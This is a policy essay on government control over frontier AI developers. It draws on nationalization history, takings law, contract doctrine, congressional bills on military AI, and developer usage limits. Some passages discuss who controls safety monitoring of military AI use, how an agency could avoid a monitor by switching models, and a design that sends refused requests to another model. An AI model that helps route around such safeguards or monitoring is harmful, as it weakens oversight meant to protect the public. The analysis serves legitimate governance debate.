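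States can also protect themselves by keeping open-weight models in reserve, since no government can switch off a copy that another state already holds. In July, British and American government institutes tested one of the best, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap. An open-weight model gives a dependent state a usable but inferior fallback, and the state would still rely on another country's developer for new versions.

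### Control without ownership

The June order gave Washington control over who could use two models but no stake in Anthropic. Some analysts expect American control of AI to grow mainly through many such partial measures, a process they call "soft nationalization". A government can require reports on large training runs, place inspectors in a developer's offices, vet its customers, approve its releases or demand a seat on its board. Combinations of these measures could meet nearly all of the government's security aims, so full ownership would be a last resort. Ownership also has particular drawbacks in the United States, where competition between private companies has driven much of the progress and several leading AI teams belong to businesses worth more than a trillion dollars. Creeping expropriation in mining and oil likewise moved control to the state while investors kept legal title.

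The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes government control over AI developers as increasing in stages. The government first monitors developers through reporting and testing. It then requires permission for some training, releases or customers, as it did in June. Later it integrates developers into its own operations, with classified development work and priority access to chips and power. Outright nationalization would follow only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

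The article lists four developments that could push Washington further: a model with plainly dangerous capabilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The theory of embedding addresses only military dependence. The article predicts that a dependent military will demand guaranteed access and the right to override a developer's limits. The Pentagon demanded that override right from Anthropic, but when the company refused, the Pentagon moved most of its classified work to other suppliers in about seven months. Dependence is a stronger reason for a takeover when no rival can do the work.

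China has more ways to pressure its developers, including model registration, data rules, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review argues that this gives Beijing less reason to seize them. A takeover could also drive away the researchers and entrepreneurs on whom Chinese AI depends. On this account, both governments would prefer to steer private companies, though Beijing can do so with less legal resistance.

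The prediction of "soft nationalization" is hard to disprove because almost any new regulation could count as a step towards it. A narrower test is who makes the final decision about a model's release and use. By that test, the June order was a large step, because Anthropic judged Fable fit for release and the government overruled it. Giving officials an early copy to test would be a much smaller step if the developer could still release the model against their advice.

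A state can also take partial ownership of a company. The Trump administration acquired a stake in the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel that gives it special rights. In June, Trump expressed interest in stakes in leading AI developers. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half of the large AI companies' stock, arguing that the companies had built their models on humanity's collective knowledge without paying for it. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes both approaches, argues that Trump's deals set a precedent for Sanders's plan. Chileanization also began with the state taking a stake of about half, though Chile paid for it.

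### What nationalization would bring a state

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (a different Sanders from the senator) argue that if investors decide OpenAI and Anthropic cannot make enough money, the government should take the companies into full public ownership before they collapse. Under their proposal, national laboratories would develop the models and public utilities would run the data centres. Congress could then direct research towards public needs, and the models would not have to serve advertisers or shareholders.

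Other proposals start from the companies' power rather than their possible failure. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for expropriating companies that are embedding themselves in the security state and rejects any rescue of their owners. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such plans, arguing that people have called for central control in every major technological revolution, always in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. That history is a reason for caution about central control, but it does not settle whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

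When Chile nationalized its mines, it got working operations, decades of ore and a workforce that knew how to extract it. A state that took over an AI developer would get model weights that soon go out of date. In an invented example, a model earns 100 in its first month and a fifth less each month than the month before. It would earn 500 over its life, 369 of it in the first six months. If the takeover kept the model off the market for those six months, the state would earn only 131, about a quarter of the total. A mine earning a steady 100 a month for thirty years would lose less than 2% from the same delay.

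Most of a developer's value lies in its ability to make the next model, and much of that ability belongs to employees who can resign. Schneier and Sanders praise the companies' scientists and engineers but would bring the highest salaries into line with civil service pay and let dissatisfied staff leave. If rival companies or foreign governments hired them, the state could end up like the Central American growers who acquired plantations while United Fruit kept the shipping. Data centres are more like mines because their owners cannot easily move them, but developers rely heavily on cloud companies for computing. A state that took over only the developer might still have to rent the machines.

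Schneier and Sanders's plan could solve part of this problem, because after a market collapse private employers might have less money to hire people away, and some researchers might prefer public work. But the state would then be taking over companies because they could not cover their costs, and it would have to pay for each new generation of models itself.

Public ownership would also end bargaining over safety conditions. Without an independent supplier and its usage policy, only the law, Congress and the government's own rules would limit an agency that wanted to use a model for surveillance. Schneier and Sanders expect democratic oversight to improve the models' values, but the same government would both own the models and use them for defence and intelligence.

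### What compensation law would require

The Fifth Amendment bars the American government from taking private property without "just compensation", which courts normally measure by market value. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that seizing half of a company's stock would violate this rule. The Cato Institute adds that calling the transfer a tax would not solve the problem. The compensation for owners in Ackerman's subtitle, "$20 and bus fare", would plainly be below market value.

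Half of a trillion-dollar developer would cost $500 billion at market value, two and a half times Schneier and Sanders's figure for the entire research portfolio that Congress manages. Paying market value would also reverse the incentive that Guriev and colleagues found in the oil industry, where states seized companies when oil prices were high. A state that must pay market value gains no windfall by buying when prices are high, so a failing developer would be cheaper to nationalize.

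In jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former engineer at a frontier developer assumes that a government can change the rules if it is motivated enough. Chile did so in 1971, when it amended its constitution to cancel the copper contracts and reduce what it owed. Congress can rewrite export law or the Defense Production Act, but it cannot remove the right to compensation by ordinary statute. A constitutional amendment could, but three-quarters of the states would have to approve it, a much higher barrier than Allende faced in Chile.

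Partial controls usually cost the government much less, because it does not normally have to compensate a company when regulation reduces its profits. Companies can still bring claims, however. TikTok argued that a law banning it unless its Chinese owner sold it was an unlawful taking, as *TakeTok* recounts. xAI made a similar argument against a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A federal court refused to suspend that law because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened its trade secrets, and the company appealed, according to Lawfare. A developer would have a stronger claim if a rule made it hand over its weights or detailed training methods.

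## How safety conditions could be made to last, and whether they should

Mining and oil companies came to expect hold-up, in which a state demands better terms once an investment is in place, and developed several protections against it. Some give the state more to lose if it breaks a promise, and others reduce the investor's losses if it does.

### What investors did about hold-up

In a stabilization clause, the state promises that later changes in its laws will not apply to the investor, or that it will compensate the investor for the loss. Mongolia's 1997 minerals law offered such agreements, which typically run for 20 to 60 years according to Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal. The mining company Centerra Gold obtained a ten-year exemption from income tax. Mongolia introduced a windfall profits tax in 2006, during a boom in resource prices, and Zambia did the same in 2008. A stabilization clause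 does little to deter a state from reneging unless somebody outside the country can enforce it.

Investment treaties are meant to supply that outsider. Two governments promise to treat each other's investors by agreed rules, and an investor who thinks the host has broken them can usually go to international arbitrators. The host then risks having to pay an award and quarrelling with the investor's home government. In Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal's analysis, a treaty can overcome hold-up because it restricts the host's ability to reopen the bargain. But they cite research by van Benthem and Stroebel to show that treaties, though more successful than stability agreements, have not prevented expropriations.

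Political risk insurance pays the investor if a foreign government seizes the investment or, under some policies, breaks the contract. Insurance and arbitration affect the bargain differently. Suppose again that a system costs the supplier 40, is worth 100 to the state and has no use elsewhere. The table applies the bargaining formula to talks held after the supplier has built the system.

| Protection | Supplier's outside option | State's outside option | Payment | Supplier's net gain |
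|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Insurance that pays 30 | 30 | 0 | 65 | 25 |
| An award of 30 with an even chance of payment | 15 | −15 | 65 | 25 |
| An award of 30 that the state is certain to pay | 30 | −30 | 80 | 40 |

Insurance pays the supplier without taking money from the state, while an award does both. Leaving aside premiums and legal fees, even a doubtful award therefore strengthens the supplier's bargaining position as much as a certain insurance payment. Insurance can also deter a state when the insurer is a powerful government, as it was for part of Kennecott's investment in Chile.

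Kennecott also made sure that other creditors would lose money if Chile defaulted. According to Moran, it sold the right to collect on future copper contracts to European banks and a group led by the Japanese company Mitsui. Chile could not repudiate the deal without offending lenders it might need later. Kennecott recovered far more than Anaconda but still lost the mine, and a single case cannot show how much the lenders mattered.

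Some chemical firms invested in stages. This leaves the state less to seize at any one time and gives it a reason to keep to the agreed terms until the next stage arrives.

Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal offer an explanation of why poor countries sign investment treaties even though signing gives up bargaining power. In their example, ten countries choose whether to sign. A country that signs gets a payoff of 9, and one that stays out gets a payoff equal to the number of countries outside. If nobody signs, each gets 10, and no country gains by signing alone. But once any two have signed, a country that stays out gets only 8, so the other eight sign too and everyone ends up with 9.

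Countries with rich mineral deposits feel less of this pressure, because many companies want access and few countries can offer it. The Pentagon is in a similar position. Several frontier developers want its business, so it has little reason to limit its own future choices unless it badly needs a developer that might refuse.

### Why an American supplier has weaker protection at home

An American developer cannot bring a treaty claim against the US government, and public political risk insurance doesn't help because it covers investments abroad. The developer does have a contract and access to American courts, which is more than Anaconda had in Chile, but federal contract law gives the government several ways to get out of a contract.

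Most federal contracts contain a termination for convenience clause, which lets the government end the contract even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The supplier recovers its costs, a reasonable profit on work done and the expense of winding up, but not the profit it expected from the rest of the contract. Courts will intervene if officials acted in bad faith, but suppliers can rarely prove this. Judge Rita Lin referred to this freedom to leave in March 2026, when she wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon hit with new blow in Orwellian court battle*.

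The sovereign acts doctrine excuses the government from some breaches of contract that its own laws or regulations cause. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man who had bought silk from the army lost money when the government, which was then running the railways, stopped carrying silk by freight. The Supreme Court held that the government, as a seller, did not owe damages for a public and general act it had carried out as a sovereign.

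*United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) set a limit on this defence. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones. In return, they let the buyers record the gap between a failing bank's debts and its assets as "goodwill" and count it towards the capital the law required. One buyer, Glendale, had a net worth of $277 million and took over a bank whose debts exceeded its assets by about $734 million. In 1989 Congress restricted this accounting, which left many buyers with too little capital.

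The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Justice David Souter's lead opinion read the contracts as promises to bear the cost if the rules changed, which left Congress free to change them. The 1989 law did not excuse the government as a general act, because much of its effect was to release the government from its own promises. However, courts will not read a contract as surrendering sovereign power unless it does so in unmistakable terms.

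OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, which would make it a kind of stabilization clause. Under *Winstar*, such a clause could not stop Congress from loosening the law. At best it would entitle OpenAI to damages, if the contract clearly placed the risk of a change in the law on the government.

Damages do little for a developer that wants to prevent certain uses of its model. The savings banks had lost capital, which a court could value, but a developer might lose almost no money if the Pentagon used its model for surveillance that the contract prohibited. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large contract claims against the government, generally awards money rather than ordering an agency to keep its promise.

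### Limits written into statute

A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, so no rival developer could undercut the limit. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced such a bill in March 2026. It would restrict three uses, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026): launching nuclear weapons, domestic mass surveillance, and lethal strikes by autonomous weapons without human authorisation. In June Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a stricter bill. It would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets and stop the Pentagon from developing fully autonomous offensive weapons, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). No other senator had joined her when she announced it, as Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reports, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments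 to the annual defence bill.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put some limits into its version of that bill on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a text that bans AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The text also requires that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. But the committee did not ban lethal autonomous weapons, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also gave much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

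Slotkin had expected the committee to adopt her bill, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The committee mostly used a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which Liang finds less specific about domestic surveillance. Under the House version, the Pentagon would update its own policy within a year and decide more of the content itself. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, concluded in July that important gaps remained in civilian protection.

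None of these limits had become law by early December. The House passed its bill in July, but the Congressional Research Service records that a motion to begin debate in the Senate won only 50 of the 60 votes it needed that month. On 4 December, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the two chambers could release a compromise within days. The weapons provisions were still undecided.

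The defence act for 2026, which is already law, mostly requires the Pentagon to study and report. One section requires it to tell Congress within 30 days if it waives its directive on autonomous weapons (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). This makes a waiver more awkward but doesn't prevent one. The directive is also easy to change. On 5 June President Trump ordered Pete Hegseth to update it within 90 days and to review it every year.

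A statute is the hardest limit on the list for the executive branch to remove, because a president who wants to repeal one needs a majority in both chambers, and usually 60 votes in the Senate. But Congress can loosen a statutory limit in the defence bill it passes every year. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules should expire after one or two years so that Congress has to revisit them. This would keep the rules current but give opponents regular chances to let them lapse.

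The Pentagon could also interpret a limit narrowly in secret, and few outsiders could challenge that interpretation. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. A supplier that sees how an agency uses its model may be one of the few parties able to notice a breach, so a statute works better alongside monitoring.

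### Trained-in limits and shared monitoring

A developer can remove a limit it has trained into a model by releasing a version without it. The state can remove the limit without the developer's help only if it holds the weights and has the skill to retrain them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* recommends open-weight models to governments because a government that holds the weights does not depend on a vendor's policy. But open-weight models are weaker, as the July 2026 test of simulated cyberattacks showed.

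The state can also switch to another developer, which is easier the more similar the models are. The developer now takes a legal risk by training refusals into a model, because in September the D.C. Circuit counted such refusals as grounds for a supply chain risk designation.

Today, one side usually controls monitoring. OpenAI controls the safety software around its models and could loosen it under pressure. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes that the state instead own the logs of every prompt, model version and human intervention, which would leave the state auditing itself.

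Shared control would require both sides to agree before anyone changed or switched off the monitoring. For example, software on a classified network might flag requests that seemed to fall under a prohibition, and the Pentagon's inspector general could review them with security-cleared staff from the developer. The Pentagon could avoid the monitoring by moving the work to another model, but the reviewers would see the drop in use. A president could also replace the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025. The arrangement would be harder to disable quietly if a congressional committee received the same records.

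Shared control would have drawbacks for the developer too. Its staff would learn about operations they could not discuss, and the company might share the blame for misuse that its staff failed to notice.

### New versions and common terms

AI developers already invest in stages, because each model soon needs a successor. A developer could include its safety conditions in the terms for every new version and withhold the next one if the state broke them. Suppose a model is worth 100 a month to the state when new and loses a fifth of its remaining value each month. After six months it is worth about 26 a month. Withholding a successor worth 100 would then deprive the state of about 74 a month, or only 10 if a rival sold it a model worth 90.

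Either side can therefore end this kind of condition by declining to renew, and how much the state then loses depends almost entirely on the rival developer. Washington is trying to limit that loss. Trump's June memorandum also gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors", according to Basumallik and colleagues. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* includes a framework for deploying new models rapidly.

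Developers could close this escape route by agreeing on common terms. The treaty example shows why such a pact is attractive but weak. All ten countries would be better off if none signed, but if two sign, the rest will follow. There are far fewer than ten frontier developers, and xAI accepted the Pentagon's clause without publishing any limits.

A pact might also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), about a hundred lawyers who defended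 poor clients in Washington refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held the boycott illegal even though the lawyers said better pay would improve their clients' defence.

Both of those cases concerned competition over price. Courts might be more sympathetic to a pact that covered only mass surveillance, but the risk to developers would be serious because the Justice Department could sue and the government could claim three times its losses as a customer. It would be safer for each developer to set its terms separately and publish them. Developers may also lobby together for a statute, because antitrust law protects joint petitions to the government. The Defense Production Act offers companies some antitrust protection for voluntary agreements, but only if the executive branch has approved them, and this administration has been demanding the opposite terms.

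### The case against a private veto

Many people who accept that the military needs limits on AI do not want developers to set them. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In California, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported Anthropic on behalf of groups as different as the Cato Institute and the First Amendment Lawyers Association.

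AFPI holds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Thayer writes that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". AFPI also argues in its brief that a vendor that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it never intends sabotage. O'Neill (2026) concludes in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that the government may treat such conditions as a supply chain concern once a company is closely involved in national security work.

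Much of this is persuasive. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, and Congress can cut a programme's funding, but neither can dismiss a developer's chief executive. A private limit may also serve motives the public would reject. If the reports about Kherson are right, Elon Musk cut off Ukrainian troops during an offensive because of his own judgement about nuclear risk. Anyone who wants Anthropic to have the power to refuse surveillance has to consider how a less scrupulous supplier would use it.

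The worry extends beyond frontier developers. Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions* describes fears that contractors could arbitrarily shut off or restrict military systems. It points out that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, which the army uses to analyse drone and satellite imagery, and that renting such software discourages the army from learning to do the work itself.

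AFPI is less convincing when it treats a negotiated limit as a veto. Accountable officials signed the contract containing Anthropic's two prohibitions before the Pentagon had embedded Claude widely. Governments routinely bind themselves by contract, and under *Winstar* the government had to pay for breaking promises its own regulators had made. If suppliers lost their contract terms once they became useful to the military, careful suppliers would have a reason not to work with it.

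### Designing systems so that any model can be replaced

A state that objects to private limits can also reduce its dependence on the companies that set them. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* explains how, and its test is whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

In the proposed design, a request first enters a layer of software that the state owns. That layer records where the data came from and selects which commercial model handles the task. The model returns its analysis in a standard format, so later software does not depend on one company's product. State-owned rules then determine whether the result is acceptable and whether a person must review it, and only an authorised official can act on it. The state can keep using an old version of a model, return to it if an update goes wrong, or switch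 to a simpler model.

The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tested it on a working military system. Adopting common formats is easier than switching models. Models fail in different ways, so a replacement needs new tests and staff need time to learn its faults. Keeping several models ready also costs money when only one is in use. Still, the Pentagon replaced Claude in most of its classified work within months, even though not all of its systems were designed for replacement, so a system that was could presumably switch faster.

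This design would take away most of a supplier's power to enforce conditions, because the software could send a refused request to another model. The conditions themselves could remain. The proposal requires human approval before any lethal action, which is close to what Anthropic wanted for autonomous weapons. But the state would own that rule and could delete it.

### What the law misses and what a developer knows

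"Any lawful use" is a weak limit where no law applies. Slotkin told defence officials at a hearing that they had "really no law" on military AI and that Congress was to blame, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. Congress is also slow. Its 2026 defence act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a common framework for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems, and developers will have released several generations of models by then. In the meantime, "lawful" often means whatever the Pentagon's own lawyers and directives allow, so the argument for deferring to elected officials supports limits set by Congress better than Hegseth's discretion.

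A developer may also know things about its model that the customer does not, because it has seen the model fail in training, in tests and across millions of other uses. The government's own lawyers described AI models in court as "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If the developer does know more, the Pentagon has good reason to listen when it warns that a model is not reliable enough to select targets.

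That knowledge justifies a warning more easily than a prohibition. An engine maker tells an air force how hot its engine can safely run, but a commander may exceed the limit in an emergency and answer for the result. A contract could treat autonomous weapons similarly by banning a model's use in them only until it meets an agreed error rate in tests both sides accept. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal note that contracts can avoid some hold-ups by stating in advance how terms will change if certain events occur.

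Mass surveillance is different, because a perfectly reliable model would make it worse. Anthropic has no special technical authority on how much a government should know about its citizens. It argues that Congress has not caught up, and a private limit based on that argument is easiest to defend if it ends when Congress decides the question. The limit would end even if Congress allowed the practice, though a developer that still objected could stop selling.

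How a developer uses its limits also matters. Elected officials can still choose a different model if the developer states its limits before the sale, gives notice before withdrawing and helps the customer move to another supplier, as Amodei offered to do. A developer that cuts off service in the middle of a battle leaves the troops relying on it without that choice.
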